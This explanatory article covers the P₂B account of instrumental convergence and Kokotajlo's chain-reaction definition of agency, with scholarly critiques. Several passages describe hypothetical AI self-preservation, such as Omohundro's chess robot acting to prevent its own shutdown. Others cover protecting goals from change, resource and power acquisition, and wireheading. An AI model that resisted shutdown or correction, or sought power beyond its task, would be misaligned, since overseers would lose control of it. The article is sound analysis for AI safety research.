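# P₂B ("Plan to P₂B Better"): agency as planning that improves its own planning

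## What the proposal says and the problem it addresses

P₂B, short for "Plan to P₂B Better", is an account of what very different goal-directed systems have in common. Others had already observed that systems with unrelated aims would pursue many of the same subgoals. An AI that plays chess and an AI that designs medicines, for example, would both do better by staying switched on, getting more computing power and learning about their surroundings. In *P₂B*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) proposed that these shared subgoals are all versions of a single subgoal, to bring about more or better planning towards whatever goal the system has.

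Someone wants to visit a sister in another city, simply to see her. Seeing her is a final goal, something a person or system pursues for its own sake. Buying the train ticket is an instrumental goal, pursued because it helps achieve another goal. The ticket is useless for most other purposes, but money and good health would help with the visit and with nearly anything else the traveller might want next year, so having them is a convergent instrumental goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that systems with very different final goals will share many instrumental goals.

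### Two lists of shared subgoals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in conference proceedings in February 2008) gave one of the first lists. Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that a sufficiently advanced system will show unless something explicitly counteracts them. He argued that goal-seeking systems will model their own workings and improve themselves. They will spell out their goals as a utility function (a rule that scores every outcome by how desirable it is) and try to act like the rational actors of economic theory. They will protect their utility function from change and their measures of success from corruption. They will also protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. In a companion paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he gave a shorter list: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

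His arguments are easiest to follow in his conference talk on the paper, whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He explained most of the list using a robot whose only aim is to play chess, though the reasoning doesn't depend on chess. If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more games, so it gives a very low score to any action that lets this happen, and it will act to prevent it. Finding a more efficient algorithm would improve every later game. More space, time, energy and matter would let it play more chess.

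Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named five categories of instrumental goals: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's present final goals), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. He pointed out that people file tax returns, which helps with almost any other goal they have, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He also qualified the list. A system with reliable expert advice may have little need of its own intelligence, and if intelligence takes resources to maintain, the system may prefer less of it. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

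A few final goals conflict with the goals on the lists. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible. Such exceptions are why the claim is limited to "almost any goal".

Each item on these lists has its own short argument, and most of the arguments are plausible individually. But it is hard to see why survival, steel and an accurate record of one's own goals belong together. Under Bostrom's definition, a subgoal qualifies if reaching it would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Kumar and Kokotajlo tried to identify what the items share that makes them all qualify, which the definition doesn't explain.

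### Who wrote what

The name P2B covers several pieces of writing, only one of which is joint work. Kumar's author page on LessWrong dates the joint post to 24 October 2021. The post defines planning, states the maxim, and argues for putting the older lists under that maxim. It does not define an agent. Kokotajlo alone defined agents as chain reactions of planning, in a follow-up post of 4 December 2021.

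On the same December day, he published an introduction and made the October post the second part of a sequence, *Agency* (2021). The sequence grew to six posts, the last of which, on why agents are powerful, is dated 6 June 2022. Kokotajlo later added a note that he was giving the rest of the sequence lower priority because others were writing good work along similar lines.

The joint post was therefore meant as a first instalment. When a reader complained that it named no application for its idea, the reader was told that the post was a step towards explaining what agency is and why it is powerful. In the same comments, Kokotajlo said his biggest influence was an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern on why AI tools tend to turn into AI agents.

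### What counts as planning

Kumar and Kokotajlo use "planning" more broadly than ordinary speech does, to cover both making a plan and carrying it out. A planner predicts the results of various courses of action using an internal world model, then takes actions whose predicted results are good. They admit that "planning-acting" would be more exact, though clunky. Informally, they describe the idea as "doing things for reasons".

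The central example of planning is a procedure that predicts the consequences of each available action, judges how good they are, and picks the action with the best ones. Almost nothing does this for every action. A driver who brakes when the brake lights of the car ahead come on has not compared braking with the alternatives. P₂B still counts the driver as planning, because its definition includes any procedure that behaves in a relevantly similar way. A planner may use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide when to calculate. It may even be "heuristics all the way down", provided that the results look like those of the full calculation in some relevant class of environments.

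That proviso has a drawback, which "Plan to P₂B Better" acknowledges in a footnote. Rules that replace calculation tend to make a system brittle, so it behaves like a planner in fewer environments. For example, a braking habit that works on a dry road can cause a skid on ice.

On this definition, whether something is a planner depends on how it behaves, whatever goes on inside. "Plan to P₂B Better" notes that readers can probably guess from this that its eventual definition of an agent will resemble the intentional stance. This is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. For example, someone playing against a chess computer cannot follow the electrical states inside it, but can predict it rather well by supposing that it knows where the pieces are and wants to win. For Dennett, the reliable success of such predictions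 is what justifies speaking of beliefs and desires at all. Things can easily qualify as planners under such a broad definition, and the paper itself raises the worry that this makes its thesis true by definition.

### The maxim and its three routes

Put plainly, the maxim is "make there be more and/or better planning towards your goal." The proposal gives three ways to follow it.

A planner can help the planners that share its goal plan better, for example by getting them new and relevant data, faster algorithms, or protection against value drift, a gradual change in what a system pursues. It can also give them better options, such as by moving them to a better location or getting them money or power. "Plan to P₂B Better" includes steps that simply carry out part of the plan in this second category. Finally, a planner can ensure that there are more planners with the goal by keeping itself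 running, recruiting subordinates, winning converts or building successors. A planner can usually affect itself most easily, so it tends to start there.

Kumar and Kokotajlo then go through the items they extracted from Omohundro and Bostrom and assign each one.

| Subgoal | Listed by | Route | The authors' reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Omohundro, Bostrom | More planners | Prevents the loss of an existing planner |
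| Goal-content integrity | Bostrom | More planners | Existing planners keep the goal |
| Utility-function preservation | Omohundro | More planners | Similar to goal-content integrity |
| Avoiding counterfeit utility | Omohundro | More planners | Similar to goal-content integrity |
| Self-improvement | Omohundro | Better planners | Improves the existing planner |
| Efficient use of resources | Omohundro | Better planners | Same as self-improvement |
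| Creativity | Omohundro | Better planners | Same as self-improvement |
| Cognitive enhancement | Bostrom | Better planners | Same as self-improvement |
| Resource acquisition | Omohundro, Bostrom | Better options | The existing planner can take more effective actions |
| Technological perfection | Bostrom | Better options, better planners or both | Same as resource acquisition, self-improvement or both |
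| Rationality | Omohundro | More planners and better planners | Similar to goal-content integrity and self-improvement |

Self-improvement and cognitive enhancement fit the maxim directly, because a planner that improves its own predictions produces better planning towards its goal. Rationality fits almost as easily. In his talk, Omohundro described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, using up time and energy without ever ending up better off. Removing that fault improves planning, and the later *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explicitly describes irrationalities as opportunities for self-improvement.

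The maxim also supports self-preservation, but only indirectly. It applies to any planner that has the goal, and the existing planner is normally the easiest one to keep. If an equally loyal and more capable successor were ready to take over, the maxim would seem to give the existing planner no reason to outlast it. Bostrom had made a similar point about software that can copy itself. He said that such a system need not care much about any one body or copy, and that the continuity of its goals becomes a key part of what survival means.

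*P₂B* lists keeping one's goals under two headings, as protection against value drift under "better planners" and as goal-content integrity under "more planners". The overlap matters little, because under either heading a planner that loses the goal no longer adds to the planning done towards it. Whether a rational system has any reason to keep its goals is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that it has no reason of the kind Bostrom described.

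Resource acquisition needs interpretation, because a company that doubles its cash does not forecast any better as a result. Its planning has improved only if "better planning" includes having more effective actions to choose from, and that reading depends on the earlier decision to count acting as part of planning. "Plan to P₂B Better" lists resource acquisition under "better planners", with a gloss about more effective actions that places it on the second route. Technological perfection splits into two kinds of improvement for a similar reason. Bostrom meant by it more efficient ways of turning inputs into valued outputs, which include both a faster algorithm for thinking and a cheaper way of building bridges.

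Avoiding wireheading, which Omohundro calls counterfeit utility, fits the maxim least well. Omohundro's chess robot might keep a register of games won. If its goal is to make the number in that register as large as possible, it can raise the number directly without playing chess. The robot may still be planning well, but it is no longer planning to win games. Avoiding wireheading therefore fits the maxim only if the robot's goal was to win games. If its goal was to raise the number, it has made no mistake, and P₂B would recommend that it continue. "Plan to P₂B Better" says only that avoiding wireheading is similar to goal-content integrity, which is true only if the robot's goal was to win games.

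### The recursive name

P2B stands for "Plan to P2B Better", a name the authors chose because they wanted something short and memorable. Replacing the inner P2B with its own definition gives "Plan to (Plan to P2B Better) Better", and this can be repeated forever. The authors took the idea of a recursive acronym from HCH, "Humans Consulting HCH", an arrangement imagined by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which a person answers questions with the help of simulated copies of that person, who can each consult further copies.

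The name conveys the feedback well. A planner plans in order to plan better, and can use the improved planning to make the next improvement. But the name has no content on its own, because every expansion still contains an unexplained P₂B and none states what should get better or for what purpose. In the plain maxim, what should get better is planning, and the purpose is to reach the goal.

### The door handle and passing the buck

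The best illustration of P₂B is a person who walks through a building while reading a phone and briefly glances up. The glance doesn't open the door, but it shows where the door and its handle are. A second later, the person has a slightly better world model than before the glance and can choose the right moment and spot to reach for the handle. One author describes noticing this as an "aha" moment. The example shows that an instance of P₂B can be very small and need not involve money or survival. The person who glances up is one planner, and the same person a moment later is a second planner with a slightly improved problem to solve.

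A planner that sees no obvious action or sequence of actions that would reach its final goal can still act so that something else, typically its own future self, is better placed to reach it. "Plan to P₂B Better" calls this passing the buck. One reader of the post recognised the habit from research. When unsure what to do next, the reader would study more textbooks and leave the decision to a future self who knew more.

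"Better placed" can mean nearer to the goal, able to approach it faster, or both. To make distance more precise, "Plan to P₂B Better" suggests in a footnote using something like edit distance, which is the number of single changes needed to turn one string of text into another. For example, "cat" is one edit away from "cart". Here the distance is between the world as it is and any version of the world in which the final goal is met. The world changes all the time, and when more planners share a goal, and they are more capable, a larger share of those changes reduces the distance to it.

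A made-up example shows how the two senses of "better placed" differ. Suppose a task has 100 equal steps left and a planner completes one a day. Ten days of training bring it no nearer to the end, but if they double its pace, it finishes on day 60 instead of day 100. With only 15 steps left, the same training would delay the finish from day 15 to the middle of day 18. Passing the buck is worthwhile when the remaining work is long compared with the detour, so "Plan to P₂B Better" tells a planner to take any obvious action that leads straight to the goal. It also concedes that "reaching" a goal suggests something achieved once and for all or not at all, whereas most goals come in degrees, like a utility function. In its view, the same point holds for those goals but would be more awkward to state, and it doesn't work out the details.

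## Whether the argument for the maxim holds, premise by premise

Kumar and Kokotajlo did not number their premises, but their case for the maxim comes down to four claims:

1. Whatever behaves like a planner is a planner.
2. Every convergent instrumental goal is a case of getting more or better planning towards one's goal.
3. More or better planning helps with almost any final goal.
4. A planner should therefore spend most of its effort on getting more or better planning.

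Claim 4 doesn't follow from the other three without a further assumption about how fast planning improves.

### Planners that cannot improve

One reader of *P₂B* objected to claim 1 with the example of a lookup table that lists the best action for every situation. A system that follows the table calculates nothing, and the table never changes, so the system has no planning to improve. Yet the best actions would often include staying switched on and gaining power. If this system pursues the usual instrumental goals without being able to plan better, then better planning can't be what those goals have in common.

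The reply in the comments was that the definition concerns behaviour, so a table that acts like a planner counts as one. On this view, the table improves its planning whenever its actions help with the goal an observer would most naturally ascribe to it. Suppose one row of the table reads "no information: look through the keyhole" and another reads "prize seen on the left: open the left door". Looking doesn't change the rows, but it lets the system act from a better one. This saves the claim only by broadening "better planning" to mean being better placed to act. A faster or wiser way of choosing is just one way to achieve that.

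We can work out mathematically how much a capable system must know about its surroundings, at least in simple settings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied environments with a finite number of states, where each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. Their agents choose actions to pursue a given goal, which may be a chain of up to n subgoals or a choice between such chains. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent may fall short of the best possible success rate on any of these goals.

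They proved that the agent's choices alone are enough to reconstruct the environment's probabilities. For a transition with probability P, the error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with no shortfall, this is 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201. The method gives the agent a series of test goals, each of which makes it choose between two incompatible subgoals. Its choice shows which one it is more likely to achieve.

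In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The reconstruction was still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The result does not extend to agents that care only about their next step. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can choose perfectly even when nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main theorem to environments the agent sees only in part, and to less general agents.

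A lookup table that could handle many long goals would therefore contain a world model, spread across its entries. The theorem doesn't cover a table that serves one fixed goal, which may be what the reader had in mind. Richens and colleagues also point out that the theorem shows only that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. Under claim 1 this doesn't matter, because the behaviour is enough.

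### The charge of triviality

Kumar and Kokotajlo answer "Fair enough" to the complaint that their broad terms make claim 2 true by definition. They defend the definitions as a useful foundation for questions about agency and agree that the more detailed lists of instrumental goals remain useful.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow made a similar complaint about the word "power". In a passage quoted in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he notes that some definitions make it "tautological that power would be instrumentally valuable to have". Such a thesis is easy to establish and therefore uninteresting.

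The complaint is stronger than the short answer in *P₂B* suggests. If "better planning" includes having better options and taking steps in a plan, then buying a train ticket to visit a sister also counts as better planning. But buying the ticket is an ordinary instrumental goal, not a convergent one. The maxim covers both kinds of goal, so it can't by itself explain why some instrumental goals are convergent. *P₂B* separates them by adding that convergent goals are useful for almost any final goal, which is close to Bostrom's original definition.

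Another reader asked why planning should come first. Resources make future plans better, but planning also lets a system use resources it couldn't use before, so one could just as easily say that planning serves resource acquisition. The reader anticipated the reply that one reaches the goal by executing plans, and answered that one also reaches it by using resources. Power is another candidate, since Tarsney thinks one could argue that all plausible convergent instrumental goals are forms of power or contribute to it, though he doesn't make that argument himself. At least one asymmetry favours planning over resources, because a planner with few resources can try to get more, but resources can't acquire a planner on their own. This gives some reason to prefer the paper's description, but it doesn't make the other descriptions wrong.

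One commenter had a narrower doubt about the phrase "more planners", and thought that extra hardware would usually do more good in one planner than divided among several, even if they coordinated. That seems right for many tasks, though separate planners can be in two places at once, and one can survive the loss of another. The maxim's wording, "more and/or better" planning, allows either approach.

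The hardest case for claim 2 is a system without a single goal. A reader imagined containing two subagents, or parts with different goals, which ought to make any trade that benefits one without harming the other. Such trades seem to make the whole more rational, but the maxim refers to "your goal" as if there were only one. The reply was that a system without goals has no convergent instrumental goals either. If the trade furthers the system's goal, it counts as self-improvement or rationality, and if it doesn't, it isn't convergently useful. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't help with someone who half wants to write a novel and half wants to earn money. Each half can follow the maxim separately, and each may well gain from a trade, but the whole person can't follow it until something settles what the whole person wants.

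### Why better planning usually helps

"Plan to P₂B Better" supports claim 3 by arguing that planning corrects itself. Plans fail because the world model is inaccurate, because the planner has too few actions to choose from, or because it wastes time working out consequences. A planner can often notice these faults and plan to fix them. The argument holds only if the planner can tell an improvement from a change for the worse, which a planner with a bad enough world model can't do.

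Data is the clearest example. Suppose a prize worth 10 is behind one of two equally likely doors, and the chooser may open only one. Guessing gets the chooser 5 on average. If looking first reduces the prize by 1, a chooser who looks gets 9. The 10 could be money, lives saved or chess games won, so the calculation is the same for many different goals.

Looking isn't always worthwhile, however. If the prize is behind the left door with probability 0.95, opening that door at once yields 9.5 on average, more than the 9 from looking first. If the right-hand door is jammed shut, nothing the chooser sees could change the choice, so the chooser gains nothing by looking, even when it is free.

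The statistician I. J. Good proved in the 1960s that free information never has negative value for someone who maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by probability. According to Tarsney, this is because anyone who receives the information can still do whatever they would have done without it.

Information that arrives later can also justify leaving a plan unfinished. *Slack in Cells, Slack in Brains*, a post of March 2026, cites P₂B as a reason not to schedule everything in detail. People don't yet know enough to plan everything in advance, so they should plan to make a better plan once they know more. The post calls the room this leaves "slack", and speculates that slack is a convergent goal for organisms that reproduce robustly. Its evidence is that many well-studied bacteria, such as *E. coli*, are about the size at which the largest share of the cell's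 volume is free. The post applies claim 3 more than it tests it.

### How far "almost any goal" extends

Tarsney comes closest to a general proof, though his subject is power. He describes each position an agent might be in by the lotteries available there, where a lottery assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. He then draws the agent's goals at random, favouring no outcome in advance. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival usually passes this test, since a living agent can normally still do nothing, which is all a dead one can do.

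Real choices rarely have this shape, because gaining one option usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. In his example, with ten possible outcomes, Plan A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Plan B lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1 in 4 and leaves the others at 1 in 12 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally prefers A, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers B, because 1 in 4 is a better chance than 1 in 9.

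This creates a difficulty for claim 3. If "better planning" means better for the goal the planner actually has, the claim holds, but an observer who doesn't know the goal often can't tell which plan is better. If it means better for goals in general, the observer can make predictions only when one option is at least as good as the other in every respect. The maxim's wording, "towards your goal", fits the first reading, but predictions about unknown systems require the second. Tarsney concludes that convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may be rather uninformative about agents in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and uses up resources.

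Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also started from random desires and found weaker tendencies. Such an agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and keep more choices open for later. In an online discussion, Gallow explained that "bias" means only a probability above 1/N, where N is the number of available choices. With 20 choices, one with a 6 per cent probability would count as favoured. Preserving desires and keeping choices open both fit P₂B, but a bias this small would support few predictions. The size of the effect may be partly due to the model, which lets the agent value two very similar outcomes quite differently, whereas most real goals give similar outcomes similar values.

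The AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues used a counting argument in 2021. In a simplified case, a very patient agent must settle permanently in one of three states, one of which is being switched off, and the states carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Being switched off has the highest reward in only two of the six possible orders, so the agent avoids it in the other four. They proved that, under certain conditions, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the position with more options as favour the one with fewer.

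Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on its actual values, not on rearrangements of them. Someone who helps an old lady across the street was probably never close to preferring to rob her, however many other ways there are to rank the outcomes. Thorstad also imagines replacing the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would now go to Dreamland. If that is right, designers can easily make agents harmless. But if it is wrong because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

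Turner has since insisted that convergence always depends on assumptions about what he calls AI psychology. The world determines which plans would work and what they would require, but which plan a system picks also depends on its goals, its rules of thumb and how it searches. For example, a system that is averse to lying and one that isn't may choose different plans for the same task.

Thorstad also questions the step from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The argument that AI will cause a catastrophe depends on a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. In Thorstad (2024), *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, he had already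 complained that such theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, even though designers' choices affect the systems' goals.

His evidence that capable systems will weigh competing values is thinner. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act given the opportunity.

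These objections don't refute claim 3 in its modest form, that better planning would help with most goals, but they weaken the inference from that claim to what a particular system will do. It is also unclear what "help" means. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to promote a goal, and considers accounts based on probability and on fit. *P₂B* suggests an account based on distance from the goal, but getting closer to a goal can leave the chance of reaching it almost unchanged. For example, someone who happens to have dialled nine digits of a ten-digit code correctly, without knowing it, is one change away from opening the safe but hardly more likely to open it.

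### When to stop improving

Claim 4 comes from a reply in the comments, which says the best way to achieve almost any goal is to focus mostly on P2B and give the goal itself "a tiny amount of cognitive effort every once in a while". This is stronger than anything in the post itself, which says only that P2B is *the* convergent instrumental goal.

A planner that follows the maxim could fall into the procrastination paradox. It reasons that if it spends today improving, it will be better placed to act tomorrow, but the same reasoning applies tomorrow, so it keeps improving and never acts. Kumar and Kokotajlo answer that P₂B isn't the only strategy a planner should follow, which is why they make an exception for obvious direct steps. They grant that the paradox can arise in simplified decision problems, but think that realistic planners can pursue instrumental goals while watching for chances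 to achieve their final ones.

One reader doubted that the exception was necessary, because planning in the paper's sense includes acting, and a good planner would already recognise when more thinking is worth less than getting some value now. A planner could then pursue nothing but P₂B and still do as well as possible. But if improvement and direct action both count as P₂B, claim 4 is no longer a reason to prefer improvement. It gives guidance only if it contrasts improvement with direct progress, and then whether it is true depends on how much each is worth.

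In an invented example, a planner has 10 periods and a stock of 1, which could stand for skill, money or computing power. In each period, the planner either grows the whole stock or collects goal value equal to its size. Collecting doesn't use up the stock. If growing doubles the stock, the best plan is to grow for 8 or 9 periods and then collect, for a total of 512, compared with 10 for collecting from the start. If growing adds only 10 per cent, collecting from the start is best, because even one period of growth reduces the total from 10 to 9.9.

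More time can reverse that result. With 20 periods and the same 10 per cent growth, growing for 9 or 10 periods and then collecting yields about 25.9, compared with 20 for collecting throughout. In general, with growth rate g and m periods left, another period of growth increases the total only if g × (m − 1) is greater than 1. Claim 4 therefore holds only when planning improves quickly and plenty of time remains. Neither condition follows from the definition of a planner. Growth also tends to slow down, as when a tenth textbook on a subject teaches less than the first.

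A planner may also stop making this calculation. *P₂B* observes that agents who replace parts of their reasoning with rules of thumb often end up pursuing P₂B, or something narrower such as money, as a final goal. It cites the AI researcher Richard Ngo's suggestion that the same will happen to mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that search for ways to achieve some goal. Power, survival and learning are useful in many environments, so they were probably useful in the one where the system was trained, and training may lead it to value them for their own sake. The post presents this as an expectation and reports no experiment. In the 10-period example with 10 per cent growth, a system that valued growth for its own sake would keep growing to the end and finish with a stock of about 2.6 but none of the goal value that growth was meant to provide.

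## Agents compared with fire: the chain-reaction definition

A planner that improves its planning can use each improvement to make the next. In December 2021, Kokotajlo based his definition of an agent on this feedback and compared agents to fire. Fire takes in heat, fuel and oxygen and gives out more heat, and as it spreads it often reaches more fuel and oxygen. An agent takes in a system that senses, learns and plans, along with some data, knowledge, money and power. It produces more or better systems of that kind, with more of those resources. The process has to keep itself going, so a planner that improves once and then stalls isn't an agent under this definition.

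Kokotajlo doubted that this definition captured everything people mean by agency. But he thought these chain reactions were important, and close enough to the ordinary idea that he would call them "agents" until someone objected.

### What corresponds to what

He names only the inputs and outputs, so matching up the rest takes some interpretation. In a bakery, for example, the owner, the recipes and the cash in the till correspond to heat already concentrated in one place. Customers' money and the facts about what they like to eat correspond to unburnt wood. The owner's savings were the spark, and opening a second shop is like a fire reaching the next tree. Oxygen has no obvious counterpart, though electricity comes close, since the bakery needs it and doesn't produce it.

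Burnt wood is gone for good, whereas money the bakery spends passes to someone else, and the bakery may earn it back. Using a recipe doesn't use it up.

A larger difference is that fire has no goal. As *Living systems* points out, nobody says that a candle flame consumes the wax because it seeks to preserve its existence. A fire burns whatever will catch nearby instead of choosing its fuel, and it can't save a log for tomorrow or cross a river in order to reach a forest. The baker can save flour for a busy week or borrow money to reach a better market. The comparison may therefore help explain how a process that feeds itself grows, but it doesn't help predict which resources a planner will seek or whether it will stop once it has enough for its goal.

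### When a process sustains itself

Suppose each step of a process triggers 0.9 further steps on average. The first step leads to 0.9 more, those lead to 0.81, and so on, and the process ends after an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 steps. If each step instead triggers 1.1 more, the expected number of steps in each round grows by 10% and passes 100 before the fiftieth round. The dividing line is 1, but a process just below it can look self-sustaining for quite a while. At 0.99, it lasts 100 steps on average.

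An average above 1 doesn't guarantee growth either. If each step leads to an average of 1.1 further steps, and the number follows a Poisson distribution, a chain that starts from a single step still dies out about 82 per cent of the time.

Kokotajlo never explains how to measure this number for an agent. One step could be a glance at a door handle or a whole financial year. It is also unclear how to add up data, money and power. He is surely right that these don't all increase each time round the loop, but that makes adding them up harder. A student who pays for a course ends the year with less money and more knowledge, and whether the loop has grown depends on how much money the knowledge is worth.

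Some competent planners seem to fall below 1. A retired engineer living on savings may have less money and influence every year and still plan a complicated journey well. Most people would call the engineer an agent. An AI system whose owner pays for its computers is harder to classify, because the loop that sustains it includes the owner's business, and it isn't obvious whether the agent is the system, the company or both together.

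### Why the range of fuels matters

Kokotajlo thinks fire matters far more than the fizzing of baking soda and vinegar because fire can burn many fuels in many places, while the fizzing needs two particular ingredients. Planning likewise works with many kinds of resources, so a P₂B loop can continue when one runs short. For example, a shop that loses its supplier can look for another.

The chemistry supports only part of this, since baking soda and vinegar don't form a chain reaction. Nothing the reaction produces sets off more of it. Saint Mary's University's *Seeing an endothermic reaction* lists the products as sodium acetate, water and carbon dioxide. The mixture also gets colder, which that page explains by saying the reaction draws heat from its surroundings. Frostburg State University's *Is heat absorbed or released when vinegar reacts with baking soda?* says instead that the reaction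 releases heat, but evaporation and the escaping gas cool the liquid.

Uranium, which Kokotajlo also mentions, is a better example of a narrow loop. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The reaction runs on very few fuels, yet it can destroy a city. A wide range of fuels makes a loop harder to stop and lets it spread further, but a narrow loop can still be extremely powerful while its fuel lasts.

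### Loops without a planner

Many processes gather useful resources without planning to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one among AI agents that do business with each other. Agents with a good reputation attract more interactions, which produce more signs of good reputation, whatever the quality of their work. It also describes a loop in which capable agents earn more money, buy more computing power and become more capable. Zhu and colleagues have shown experimentally that more capable agents get better results when they negotiate with other agents, which supports the link from capability to money. Tomašev and colleagues extrapolated the rest of the loop, from money through computing power back to capability.

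In December 2021, Kokotajlo answered that such a loop presumably doesn't count as an agent unless it results from some sort of planning. Other definitions use quite different criteria. In Edge's *The Adjacent Possible*, an autonomous agent is something that can reproduce itself and perform at least one thermodynamic work cycle, a repeating process that uses energy to do work. A bacterium qualifies because it divides and spins its flagellum to swim towards sugar. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats persistence through replication as the minimal feature of agency. It argues that an AI system trained on a reward chosen by an engineer hardly has agency of its own, because the engineer sets its standard of success.

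Kokotajlo's definition doesn't depend on where a goal came from. An AI system that kept improving its planning towards an engineer's goal would count as an agent, while the bacterium probably would not. This suits his purpose of explaining what wins competitions for resources, since a system may compete just as hard for an inherited goal as for one it set itself.

### Six levels of agency

In *Gradations of Agency* (May 2022), Kokotajlo sorted ways of choosing actions into six levels to find out what planning adds. His examples for the lowest levels are creatures that run from red things and towards green ones. The examples below extend this idea to berries.

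| Level | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do what worked for your ancestors | A bird hatches with an aversion to red berries |
| 2 | Do what worked for you | A bird avoids red berries after one has made it sick |
| 3 | Do what worked for others like you | A bird eats what healthy birds nearby are eating |
| 4 | Do what works best when you imagine it | A hiker pictures being ill far from home and leaves an unknown berry alone |
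| 5 | Think in ways that have worked for you | The hiker has learned which berries need careful thought and which need only a glance |
| 6 | Think in ways that worked for others, or that you predict will work | The hiker adopts a botanist's method of identification, or works out a better one in advance |

Planning begins at level 4. Each level takes more computation than the one below and, if done well, works in a wider range of situations. Using the highest level all the time would be wasteful, so a realistic system switches between levels. For example, someone may plan their first few attempts at brushing their teeth and later do it automatically. At level 5, the system learns when to switch.

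Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that level 6 combines two abilities that differ greatly in difficulty. People learn ways of thinking by imitation all the time, for instance at school, but many would find it hard to learn them from imagined experience. She would make these separate levels, and Kokotajlo agreed. He had given an example of each from his own life. He learned by imitation when he read about maximising expected utility and began to do rough calculations of that kind. Then he read about cases in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominates the calculation, imagined how the method would behave in various situations, and decided to keep it with some changes.

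Krakovna and Kokotajlo also disagreed about which level humans belong at. Krakovna's quick estimate placed most humans at levels 4 to 5, the game-playing program AlphaZero at level 5, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at level 4 with the right prompting. Kokotajlo would have put humans at level 6, though with most of their thinking at lower levels. Since two specialists disagreed about humans, the levels are probably too loose to classify an unfamiliar system with confidence.

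Kokotajlo credits the idea to Dennett, by way of Kumar. *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) describes the "Tower of Generate and Test" that Dennett set out in two 1990s books. Darwinian creatures, at the bottom, adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives. Popperian creatures try out actions internally and discard the bad ones before doing anything risky. Gregorian creatures use language and other social tools to benefit from others' discoveries.

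Dennett's first three categories closely match Kokotajlo's levels 1, 2 and 4. Dennett puts learning from others at the top, whereas Kokotajlo puts simple imitation below planning. But Dennett had language in mind, and learning a way of thinking from a book belongs at level 6, so the two schemes differ less than they seem to.

Godfrey-Smith asks whether the stages come in a fixed order. He adds a kind of learning that Dennett's tower leaves out, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs did with the bell and the food. In a 2013 survey of invertebrate learning, the animals that could learn by trial and error were a subset of those that could learn such associations, which is some evidence for an order. But researchers had reported trial-and-error learning in bees and crabs but not in spiders or wasps, so it probably evolved several times. Specialists also dispute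 how sharply the two kinds of learning differ. AI systems need not follow the order of animal evolution. A language model gets most of its abilities by learning to predict human writing, which is closest to level 3.

### The revision of June 2022

The levels led Kokotajlo to change his mind about what mattered most. In *Why agents are powerful* (2022), he asked whether a loop like P2B strictly needs a planner and answered "sorta". A level 3 imitator does no planning, but it can behave remarkably like a P2B loop when it has successful examples to copy. It tends to do worse when there is nobody to copy.

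He thought it was probably better to define the basic notion of an agent as any self-sustaining loop that feeds on resources such as data, money and political power and spreads to get more of them, rather than keep the original definition, under which agents start at level 4. P2B loops would then be an especially important case, like burning wood among the reactions that turn fuel into heat and more of the same reaction. He added that very large loops tend to have planners directing them, and the largest tend to have systems at level 6 or above.

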